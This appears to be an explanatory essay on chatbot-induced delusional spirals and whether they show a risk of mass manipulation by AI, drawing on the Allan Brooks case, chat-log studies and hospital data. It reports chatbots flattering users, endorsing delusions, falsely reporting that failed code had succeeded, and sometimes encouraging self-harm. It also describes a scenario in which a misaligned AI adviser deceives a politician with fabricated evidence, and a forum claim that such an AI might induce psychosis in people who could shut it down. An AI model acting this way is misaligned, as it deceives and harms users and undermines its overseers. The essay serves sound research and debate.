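# What chatbot-induced delusions show about the risk of mass manipulation by AI

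## Delusional spirals and the conclusions drawn from them

Since 2025, journalists, psychiatrists and computer scientists have described people who came to hold delusional beliefs, or sank deeper into them, over weeks of conversation with a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Some observers take the episodes as a sign that people are easy to manipulate. Nobody designed these products to deceive their users, and these observers worry about what an AI system with that aim could do to whole populations. Others, drawing on the same small set of cases, answer that the affected users are few and were already vulnerable, so the cases show little about everyone else.

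### What the words mean

A delusion is a fixed, false belief that a person holds despite clear contrary evidence and that their community does not share. The last condition excludes ordinary religious beliefs. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, through delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. A person can have a delusion without hallucinations or disordered thought.

The press calls the chatbot cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous complains that people now apply the label to any case involving a chatbot. He and two co-authors sort the cases by the part the chatbot plays. It may be a catalyst, setting off symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, or an amplifier of symptoms that a patient already had. It may be a co-author, helping to build a story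 that pushes the user towards risky acts. Or it may only be the object of the delusion, as when a man who is already developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. That man would probably develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot. The catalyst cases are the only ones in which a chatbot makes a well person ill, and Torous thinks they are very rare.

"Delusional spiral" is a better term here because it describes a course of events without assuming a diagnosis. It means a long series of chatbot conversations in which a user's false belief grows stronger and more elaborate. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the user offers a grandiose or paranoid idea and the chatbot affirms it and helps build on it, without pushing back as a friend or therapist would.

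The affirmation stems from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter and validate the user. Sycophancy comes partly from training, in which developers have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model towards the ones rated highly, because people tend to rate flattery highly.

### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

The best-documented spiral is Allan Brooks's. Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, had no history of mental illness. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported his case in The New York Times in August 2025, in an article that also ran in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. They had the full transcript, which contained some 90,000 words from Brooks and more than a million from ChatGPT, exchanged over 300 hours in 21 days.

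It began on 6 May 2025, when Brooks's eight-year-old son wanted him to watch a children's video about the digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. The conversation drifted to physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the reporters, identifies this as the point where ChatGPT's answers, which had been fairly straightforward and accurate, became flattering.

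Brooks, who had not finished high school, had doubts. Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Over the three weeks he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and got reassurance every time. He was right to question an extraordinary idea, but he kept asking the chatbot that had given it to him.

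By the fifth day Brooks had named the chatbot Lawrence, and the two had a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs meant to crack the encryption that protects payments and private messages. When the programs made little progress, ChatGPT reported success anyway, and Brooks lacked the expertise to notice. If he could break encryption, others could too, so at ChatGPT's urging he wrote to security professionals and the US National Security Agency. One government mathematician replied, asking for evidence. ChatGPT told Brooks that nobody else had answered because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. He was skipping meals, sleeping little and smoking more cannabis than usual. His best friend, who was following events through text messages, was drawn in too.

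A second chatbot ended the spiral. Late in May, Brooks described the affair to Gemini, which he used at work, and Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He went back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long argument.

When Hill and Freedman gave excerpts of the conversation already under way to a version of Gemini and to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, both carried on much as ChatGPT had, confirming the supposed breakthroughs. Gemini had been able to help because it received the whole story in a single message instead of adding to it piece by piece, not because it was a more sensible product.

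Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs that Brooks had a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist Brooks began seeing that July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The strict definition of a delusion, which requires fixed conviction, gives the therapist some support. Brooks asked 50 times whether he was wrong, and he gave up the belief once an outside opinion went against him.

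This disagreement affects what we can conclude from the case. If Vasan is right, the transcript records what a chatbot does to someone who is entering a manic episode, perhaps because of a predisposition (a raised risk of psychosis, diagnosed or not, that existed before the chatbot use). If the therapist is right, a chatbot talked a more or less ordinary man into believing something absurd for three weeks. Although this is the best-documented case, it does not settle which of them is right.

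### The Stanford chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where they identified the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. After reading samples, the researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or a chatbot might do in a message. They then used a language model to label each message with the codes that applied, and to check its labels, they had human raters label 560 of the messages.

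The table lists the most common chatbot behaviours. The percentages are averages across the 19 users, so the one user who accounts for almost a third of all the messages counts no more than the others. The last column shows how many of the model's positive labels in the check sample a majority of human raters agreed with.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Labels upheld by human raters |
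|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Brought in themes such as awakening or emergence | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misstated its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

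The figure for claims of sentience looks solid, but the 37.5% figure for grand significance may be much too high. If human raters rejected the same proportion of labels across all the logs as they did in a sample of 13, the true rate would be nearer 12%, though that sample is too small to be reliable. Moore and colleagues also put the share of chatbot messages with any kind of sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Even so, the broad findings hold. The chatbots constantly praised users and endorsed delusions at nearly twice the rate of the users, 15.5% of whose messages showed delusional thinking.

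All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and 15 sent it at least five messages expressing romantic interest. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, from either party, as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or it may have been more likely to come up with users who would have talked for a long time anyway. The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and one of the 19 users died by suicide. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%.

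The way participants were recruited limits what the study can show. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers recruited volunteers through a survey, with a notice that mentioned unintended harm from chatbots. More logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped to found, and journalists referred some of the participants. The researchers then dropped any log that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study cannot show how common delusional conversations are. It also had no comparison group. Without data on people who received the same praise from the same model and were unaffected, we cannot tell whether 65% is an unusual amount of praise or just how GPT-4o wrote to everyone. The researchers also had no medical records, so they could not establish who had a predisposition.

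The study is also not fully independent of the press coverage. Some participants had already told their stories to reporters, and Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for help in finding participants. Treating the newspaper cases and the chat logs as separate evidence would therefore count some people twice.

### Who leads whom

A chatbot that agrees with a deluded user does not necessarily make the user worse. People have long had delusions about radio and television, and television is not thought to have caused their illness. Dohnány and colleagues proposed in 2026 that chatbots are different because they and their users influence each other in a feedback loop, in which the user voices a belief, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with more conviction.

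Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this idea on the logs of the same 19 users. In their statistical model, each delusional message from either party raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and this effect fades at a rate estimated from the data. The model has four channels of influence: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each party on its own later messages. When the researchers removed the chatbot-to-user channel and refitted the model, the fit became far worse. The test statistic was 2,988, and anything above about 16 would have been significant at the one-in-a-thousand level.

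In these estimates, a delusional message from the user has a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect is gone in less than one reply. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but lasts longer. The largest accumulated influence is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which on average roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. The chatbot's accumulated influence on the user raises the odds by a little under half. Users tended to start the delusional exchanges, and the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages sustained them. Gemini's behaviour in the Brooks case fits this well, since it went along with the story when the conversation included the earlier messages and rejected it when they were absent.

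This is better evidence than anecdote, but it is not proof. The method shows that chatbot messages help predict what users write next, but a third factor could produce the same pattern. For example, a user who has not slept for three days may write more delusional messages and also prompt more of them from the chatbot. An experiment that deliberately drew people into delusions would settle the question, but it would be unethical. Mehta and colleagues state that their findings do not extend to all chatbot users.

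### Three claims that get run together

People who argue from these cases to the danger of manipulation by AI are usually making three claims, often without marking the joins.

1. Chatbots worsen delusions in some people.
2. The same means can move ordinary people, who have no particular risk of psychosis.
3. A system with a purpose could do this to very many people, or to the people who matter most.

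A discussion can move from psychiatric patients to the general population within a paragraph. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports a paper in which Morrin and colleagues advise clinicians to ask their patients about AI use, and then warn of changes already under way in the minds of "millions if not billions of people". Cases of psychosis are not evidence for that warning, though it may turn out to be right.

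The most modest claim is that chatbots worsen delusions in some people, and the Brooks transcript and the Stanford logs are both directly relevant to it. Supporting it doesn't require a representative sample, because "some people" can be a handful. Psychiatrists differ on how settled it is. Kumari (2026) declared in a British Journal of Psychiatry editorial that chatbot psychosis is "no longer just a hypothesis". Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to prompts that suggested psychosis, but this doesn't establish how such responses affect patients. The Columbia University group working on the question told Columbia Magazine that it would take larger studies to verify that chatbots are fueling psychosis. The claim is probably true, because the feedback loop is plausible,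 the timing in the logs fits it, and in at least one case the belief collapsed soon after the user encountered a contrary opinion.

None of that shows that ordinary people can be persuaded by the same means. Testing this would require an experiment that randomly assigned people who weren't selected for having been harmed to either a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then measured what each group believed. Brooks's friend provides some evidence, since he got excited without having a delusional conversation of his own, but he was trusting the word of a man he had known for 20 years.

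The claim about a system with a purpose goes even further beyond the evidence, because the chatbots in these cases had no purpose of their own. Jared Moore, first author of the chat-log study, told Stanford HAI that the problem is less "the evil AI" than a badly calibrated tendency to defer to the user. Nobody chose what Brooks would believe or gained from his believing it. A deliberate persuader would have to bring people to a belief of its own choosing. That might be harder than amplifying ideas they already had, or it might be easier for a system that was trying to persuade them.

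The gap between the claims is a problem for the sceptics too. If all 19 of the Stanford users had a predisposition, that would be a good reason to stop citing them as evidence about the general public. But it would leave open whether a capable system could use arguments and evidence, instead of flattery, to change the minds of people who would never fall into a spiral.

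## The case that spirals show people are easy and cheap to manipulate

People who argue that delusional spirals show a risk of mass manipulation usually give only part of the argument, in a remark about one case, a forecast or a warning to colleagues. The strongest version that can be assembled from these parts has five premises.

1. Nobody aimed at the harm.
2. It took only text, and it cost the chatbot companies almost nothing per user.
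3. Some of the people it happened to had no known psychiatric history.
4. Deliberate optimization usually beats accident.
5. The same few systems talk to more than a billion people.

On this view, the harm observed so far is a lower bound on what a capable persuader could do. If a chatbot can lead someone into delusion by accident, a goal-directed persuader (a person or AI system that chooses what to say to produce a particular belief or action) should be able to do at least as much on purpose.

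People disagree about how strongly the spirals support this case. In online discussions of AI safety, some call them clear proof that today's AI can already hack human minds, and they expect more ordinary users to become susceptible as the models improve. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are more cautious. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say the cases provide only "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy people.

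### An accident, up to a point

In 2025 Geoff Lewis, a venture capitalist with a large stake in AI companies including OpenAI, posted that he had used ChatGPT to uncover a "non-government agency". He wrote that it had harmed more than 7,000 people and "extinguished" 12. The posts alarmed many people in the technology industry, and Wilkins collected their reactions in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*. The most useful reaction was from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who explained where the idea of the agency had probably come from.

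ChatGPT's replies to Lewis resembled the stories of the SCP Foundation, an online fiction community whose members write horror in the form of jargon-filled research reports. These stories total more than 30 million words, so the internet text used to train chatbots contains a lot of them. Lewis happened to use phrases typical of the genre, ChatGPT continued in the same style, and its replies led Lewis to write more of the same. None of this required a plan, and neither does the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the chatbots are acting strategically. They point out that when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it does not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

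The delusions are also similar across users, often involving an awakening chatbot or a secret mission. A system that searched for each person's weak spot would probably produce more varied beliefs. People worried about manipulation could reasonably infer that AI could manipulate people more effectively if someone tailored the message to each victim, which nobody has done yet. The similarity could also mean that flattery works only for a narrow range of beliefs, mostly about the chatbot and the user's own importance.

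"Accident" is a little too generous a word, though. No developer wanted delusions, but developers did train their models to win people's approval, and their companies gain when people keep coming back. In a New York Times interview excerpted by Longreads (2025), Yudkowsky bitterly asked what a person slowly going insane looks like to a corporation, and answered, "It looks like an additional monthly user." Even if no executive ever thought this way, developers had already heavily optimized the chatbots in these cases to please people, which is part of what a manipulator would want. These cases may therefore be closer to deliberate manipulation than people who make the argument assume.

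### Cheap text and a billion readers

A human con artist would have had to spend 300 hours on Allan Brooks, but generating the text costs a chatbot company very little by comparison.

Brooks gave up much more, because the 300 hours were his own time. In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, says that trouble can arise in users with no previous psychological problems. He adds that these users typically spend hours on end with chatbots, often in place of human company, sleep or even food. Lack of sleep can produce psychotic symptoms by itself, so the chatbot's text was not always the only cause. A manipulator would need that much of someone's time, but people freely give it to a chatbot they find useful or affectionate, and a manipulator who controlled such a chatbot would already have an audience.

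ChatGPT alone has a billion users, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He thinks companies make AI safer by releasing it, studying what goes wrong and correcting it, and he sees ChatGPT's record at that scale as proof that this works.

A company can also change what all of those users hear at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it later said had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that OpenAI had instructed the model, in hidden text it received before each conversation, to "match the user's vibe". By 28 April, after complaints, OpenAI had replaced this with an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Within three days of the update, OpenAI had tried to change how the model behaved in millions of private conversations by rewriting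 a few sentences, though this did not cure the problem. Someone with worse intentions and access to the same instructions could make the same kind of edit.

However, a long list of cases does not by itself show that the typical user is easy to manipulate, because chatbots have so many users. If something goes wrong for one user in a million, a billion users will produce a thousand cases, enough for years of news coverage. The number of people within reach is still a good reason to worry about what a successful manipulator could do.

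### No known history

The argument needs cases of people with no psychiatric history, such as Brooks, to apply beyond psychiatric patients. Another case is Eugene Torres, whom ChatGPT told that the world "was built to contain you" and that he was waking up. In the article that Longreads excerpted, Kashmir Hill wrote that Torres had no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality. That description leaves room for other conditions, and Torres had been taking medication for anxiety and sleep problems, which ChatGPT told him to give up.

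Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI appears to have induced psychosis in various people who were not about to have an episode anyway, many of them without a history or any worrying risk factors. They rely on press stories, chiefly from Futurism and Rolling Stone. A reporter can ask a family about past diagnoses, but neither the reporter nor the family can rule out a predisposition. Everyone who develops a psychotic illness has no history of psychosis until their first episode. The share of known cases with no history is also disputed.

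Lewis's case has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky called it "a small iota of bad news" about ChatGPT's ability to produce such episodes, while granting that Lewis was probably "atypically susceptible" for someone who managed $2 billion. He was arguing against the comforting idea that this only happens to people of low status, whom AI companies can get away with harming. A rich investor's posts are evidence against that idea, but they are much weaker evidence that chatbots can do this to healthy people, because wealth does not protect anyone from psychosis.

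### What optimization would add

The idea that a deliberate persuader would be more effective than an accidental one rests on a method that advertisers and social media companies already use, called a multi-armed bandit algorithm. The algorithm shows different messages to different people and records which messages get the desired response. It then sends the successful ones to more people, without anyone needing to know why they work, and keeps testing the others in case they do better. A persuader that did this with conversations would keep what succeeded and drop the rest, whereas an accidental persuader would keep both.

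The method depends on measuring success, which is harder for persuasion than for advertising. Advertisers can record a click immediately, but a change of conviction may take months, and the person may hide it or later change back.

Experiments nonetheless suggest that AI systems are good at deliberate persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems competed with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems won reliably, even when the humans chose the issue, researched it in advance and stood to earn £1,000 bonuses. This supports the premise, but Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to how quickly AI can produce large quantities of information, whereas the chatbots in the spirals relied heavily on praise and agreement.

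*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) proposes a third means, trust earned by being right. In its example, an AI adviser has given a busy politician excellent advice for a long time. The AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it now claims that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. A think-tank report and a flood of emails from constituents seem to support this claim, but AI has fabricated or amplified much of the evidence. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find. The lie looks no different from the true and equally surprising things the AI has said before.

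The essay answers three objections to this scenario:

- **Governments will be slow to adopt AI.** They are already adopting it: in January 2026 the US defence secretary announced plans to put leading models on every network in the department.
- **People resist claims that they have an incentive not to believe.** A competent adviser creates an incentive in the other direction, because officials who distrust it will work more slowly than rivals who don't.
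- **The truth will come out, perhaps because a second AI exposes the first.** People have often clung to false beliefs while others tried to correct them, and the second AI would need both a motive to speak up and a position from which to see the lie.

The last reply is the weakest. The essay concedes that competing AIs could help, and it assumes for the sake of argument that nobody has taken precautions. It concludes only that a powerful AI could persuade most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning on a trusted adviser, but probably not to believe that 1+1=3. That kind of persuasion is a more plausible route to influence over ordinary people than anything in the Brooks transcript. But the essay mentions chatbot psychosis in only one sentence, and its argument would be just as good if no spiral had ever occurred.

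The spirals almost certainly set a lower bound on what an AI persuader could do, in the narrow sense that it could at least run the same flattering chatbot and get the same results. But those results are an unknown and possibly tiny number of people, pushed towards beliefs that nobody chose. The spirals can't set a minimum for how well a persuader could bring ordinary people to beliefs of its own choosing, because they contain no example of it.

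Computer security has a similar distinction. A program that crashes on random input has a flaw worth investigating, but many such crashes give an attacker no control over what the program does next.

### A different use of the same cases

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the spirals mostly as evidence about chatbots, not about how easy people are to manipulate. When asked whether it should flatter someone who is losing touch with reality, ChatGPT will say no and explain why, yet it has flattered such a person in a long conversation. They conclude that a model can describe good behaviour correctly without being guided by that description.

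They compare it to a man called John, who agrees that telling a friend on the edge of psychosis that he is a genius would be harmful, and then tells him so. They argue that nobody should give John a great deal of power, even if his friends were unusually fragile and he is helpful to everyone else. For their purpose, this is a good answer to the objection that the users "were about to break anyway". But it doesn't help show that healthy people are easy to manipulate, because the friends' fragility matters most for that claim.

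Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers tried to stop the behaviour and could not do so quickly. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its new model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of the prompts in a test designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%, but Yudkowsky and Soares found ChatGPT still sycophantic later that month. They expected companies to control the visible problem eventually, but thought the cause would remain, because training produces motives that only roughly match what the developers wanted.

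If developers cannot reliably steer a model away from flattery, a government or company might also have trouble steering it towards promoting one precise belief, which slightly weakens the manipulation argument. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that this is not much of an obstacle in a short conversation on a set topic, but it might be over weeks of open-ended talk. A misaligned AI would not have this difficulty, because it would be pursuing its own aim.

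### Warnings that did not start from the spirals

Concern about AI persuasion predates the cases of chatbot-induced delusions. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might "lead to some very strange outcomes". He gave no mechanism or date. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported it as a warning. By October 2025, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to the summary of his Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

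His forecast has come true in the laboratory, if beating champion debaters counts as superhuman. It is less clear whether it has come true outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, also counts deception, relationship-building and inventing new ideologies as persuasion, and finds it surprisingly hard to know how good current systems are at persuasion in this broader sense. People understand AI's abilities in mathematics or hacking much better.

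Also in 2023, an argument appeared among people concerned with AI safety that anyone who thinks human minds are safe from manipulation should have to show it. The argument applies the computer security term "attack surface", meaning all the points at which a system can be exploited, to human belief and judgment. Its main example is status. People avoid ideas that they associate with ridiculous people, so someone could bury a true idea by arranging for ridiculous people to be its loudest advocates. On this view, if one such weakness exists, there are probably others, and large technology companies have had the data and algorithms to search for them for about ten years.

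This is a reasonable rule for defenders, since a bank buys a safe before it is robbed, but it is weak as a claim about the world. Its proponents accept that a society under successful covert manipulation would look much like the present one, so we cannot tell whether they are right by looking at society. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay based heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, also gives a reason to expect the opposite. People have always lived among others who would gain by deceiving them, so evolution should not have left easy ways for an untrusted party to manipulate them. The essay adds that the effects of persuasion through social media have probably been exaggerated.

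The word "untrusted" matters because Brooks trusted ChatGPT enough to take his doubts to it. The politician in the 2026 scenario trusts the AI for better reasons than Brooks had. Defences that evolved against strangers and rivals may give people little protection from an adviser they have chosen to rely on. *Risks from AI persuasion* itself acknowledges that progress in AI could make even brief attempts at persuasion much more effective.

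By 2025, the spirals had made these concerns practical. In one online discussion, a participant urged AI safety workers to use chatbots as little as possible. The participant argued that superhuman persuasion might arrive within two years, and that a misaligned AI would have a motive to disable the people most likely to shut it down, perhaps by inducing psychosis in them. Several readers disagreed. Some thought that chatbots' tendency to match the user's mood and play along with a role explained the known cases without any intent. Others answered that driving customers mad is bad for business, or that an AI capable of such a plot would have more direct ways to achieve its goals. One compared chatbots to Ouija boards, which involve no demon but can badly frighten people by reflecting back what they put in.

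Another objection was that most chatbots forgot each conversation when it ended, and so could not influence anyone over time. That objection is weaker now, because companies have since given their chatbots memory across conversations. The objection about intent is stronger. It means the spirals are not evidence that a chatbot with a purpose already exists, though it does not show that such a chatbot would be harmless.

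### What the sceptics concede

Sceptics agree that nobody intended the harm, and their own explanation, that an agreeable chatbot met a vulnerable person, depends on this. They also agree that text is cheap to produce, that chatbots have many users, and that deliberate optimization usually works better than accident. The disagreement is about how far that last rule applies to healthy adults with friends, other sources of information and some experience of being lied to.

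Pierre accepts that trouble can start in people with no previous problems, but he calls such cases rare and thinks trouble is more likely in people who already have mental-health issues. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist interviewed for Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, says AI can set off the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions. If Chancellor is right, a user with no psychiatric history who falls into a spiral probably had an unnoticed predisposition, and we can learn little from the case about people without one.

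The psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubts that many people are affected. But he concedes in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* that strange ideas can take hold "even in healthy brains" when they pass from person to person in a large group, because most people believe what their friends believe. Psychiatrists would not call such beliefs delusions, since the community shares them. The diagnosis would not matter to a manipulator, though, and a chatbot that a whole circle of friends consults could give all of them the same idea.

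## The case that the affected users are few and already vulnerable

John Torous, the psychiatrist who helped sort the chatbot cases into four kinds, specializes in psychosis. When he began reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, he expected a wave of patients, but he told the Harvard Gazette that it never came and that his colleagues are not seeing people who come to hospital saying AI made them ill.

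Much of the sceptical case rests on this mismatch between what newspapers report and what clinics see. Sceptics reason that if chatbots could make ordinary people lose touch with reality, products with a billion users would have filled the wards by now. They say the patients who do turn up were mostly ill already, or about to be. Many also argue from psychology that healthy adults are hard to talk into anything they were not already inclined to believe. That argument does not depend on the patient counts, which are not very good.

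### What hospital records contain

The largest count comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there, unlike Torous, had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, and they checked the records to see how common this was. Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the centre gave mental health care to 215,712 people between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, and the researchers linked chatbot use to psychosis in 28 of them, or about one in 7,700.

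*'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes how the researchers searched 578,058 records for words to do with AI, kept the patients who had a diagnosis of psychosis, and read their notes. This left 73 people. In 28 of them, chatbot use seemed to have made the symptoms worse. Another 28 had worked AI into their delusions, much as earlier patients did with the radio, but nothing in their notes suggested that they used AI. The remaining 17 used chatbots in an everyday way.

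The researchers sorted the 28 linked cases by Torous's four roles. The chatbot was an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. One case did not fit any role. The records of more than 215,000 patients therefore include three people in whom a chatbot may have triggered a new psychosis. The psychiatrist Iris Sommer, who was not involved in the study, found the number of linked cases surprisingly low.

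Chatbots are probably not sending healthy people to hospital in large numbers. The more detailed figures are less reliable, because they come from a single hospital and nobody has validated the four roles clinically. A case was also counted only if a clinician had recorded that the patient used a chatbot, and clinicians do not routinely ask.

Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes how Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of "ChatGPT", and found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients. The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, including 11 whose delusions it might have worsened. Some of the others who might have been harmed had used a chatbot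 to ask about methods of self-harm or to fixate on calories. The notes also showed that 32 patients had used one to learn about their symptoms, talk things through or feel less lonely, and 20 had used one for practical tasks.

Eleven in 54,000 is about one patient in 4,900, which is close to the Vanderbilt rate. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because both studies miss chatbot use that was never recorded. Only about one Danish patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot, and by the middle of 2025 the share who used one must have been far higher. If it was a tenth, the notes picked up one user in 43. We can't multiply the 11 cases by 43, since a patient is more likely to mention a chatbot that has called him a prophet than one he uses for everyday tasks. But Østergaard is surely right that the recorded cases are "the tip of the iceberg". *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature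 review on patients' use of chatbots, adds that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it, which a psychiatrist would need to know to judge its part in a delusion.

Records can also overstate the harm. A note that a patient talked to ChatGPT and got worse does not show that ChatGPT was the cause. The patient might have got worse anyway, as Østergaard's team accept, or might have turned to the chatbot because the delusion had already begun. Lee reports that Julia Sheffield, the Vanderbilt study's senior author, says it cannot establish whether AI use causes or worsens psychosis. Lee concludes that the most important thing about the 0.013% is how poorly anyone is counting. That seems fair, but poor counting could not hide a catastrophe. If chatbots had made even one psychiatric patient in 100 psychotic, Vanderbilt would have had more than 2,000 such patients,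 and someone would have noticed the problem without a keyword search.

### Asking friends instead of doctors

People who never see a doctor leave no medical record, but their friends may notice that something is wrong. In 2025 Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, without telling them the subject in advance, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to respond. He asked whether they, their families, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said yes, reporting 77 cases in total.

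Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 people close to them, or 623,400 in total, which gave a rate of one in 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for about a year, so he rounded this to one case per 10,000 people a year. To test the method, he also asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied 0.3% for twins, against a true figure of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3%. This is strong evidence that respondents can count the people they know, but weaker evidence that they can spot psychosis, which people may hide.

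Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and sounded like more than, say, a romance with a chatbot.

| What the respondent reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| A diagnosed psychotic illness before the chatbot use | 19 |
| No psychotic illness, but a major risk factor, such as certain drugs, PTSD or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No risk factor mentioned; the person took up strange ideas but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
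| No risk factor mentioned; the person became fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the six people in the last row fit the frightening scenario in which a chatbot drives a healthy person mad. They are a tenth of the cases, so Alexander estimated the annual rate under this strict definition at one in 100,000. He offers both figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. Nobody else had tried to estimate the rate when he made them, and they are still about the best available for people outside hospitals.

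Sceptics naturally cite the six, but the 16 people in the row above may matter more to the question of manipulation. They came to believe that a chatbot had awakened, or took up crank mathematics, and otherwise carried on with their lives. Alexander leaves them out of the strict count because they were not clinically psychotic, but that distinction would not matter to a manipulator. However, respondents volunteered the risk factors, so a friend who had a bad experience with drugs ten years ago is in the wrong row if the respondent did not know about it or did not think to mention it.

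Published case reports are consistent with the survey. Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer examined them in *Manipulating Minds*, a report for the think tank RAND on what AI-induced psychosis might mean for national security. They counted 49 documented cases, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. Most of the people affected had earlier mental health conditions or delusions, while a minority "might have had no prior mental health concerns". That minority may be smaller than it looks, because a predisposition is hard to rule out and reporters have an incentive to pick people with no history, whose stories are more alarming. The cases are too few and too haphazardly collected to show much about proportions, and Treyger and colleagues themselves call the evidence sparse and uneven.

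### Coincidence among a billion users

Psychosis was common long before chatbots, which gives sceptics an argument that doesn't depend on case reports. In *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from around the world and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. This is the base rate, meaning how often new cases occur in a population before we consider any suspected cause.

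At that rate, a billion people would produce about 266,000 new cases a year, or about 730 a day, even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people will be using a chatbot as they fall ill. A man who habitually uses ChatGPT and has begun to suspect that his neighbours are watching him may well type the suspicion into it, and ChatGPT may well agree with him. His family would later find a transcript that looks like a delusional spiral, although the chatbot did not make him ill.

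The same argument makes a figure from OpenAI less alarming. In 2025 the company announced that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. Among a billion users, this would be 700,000 people. The figure includes people who have had a psychotic illness for decades and happen to use ChatGPT, and it does not distinguish them from anyone the chatbot harmed.

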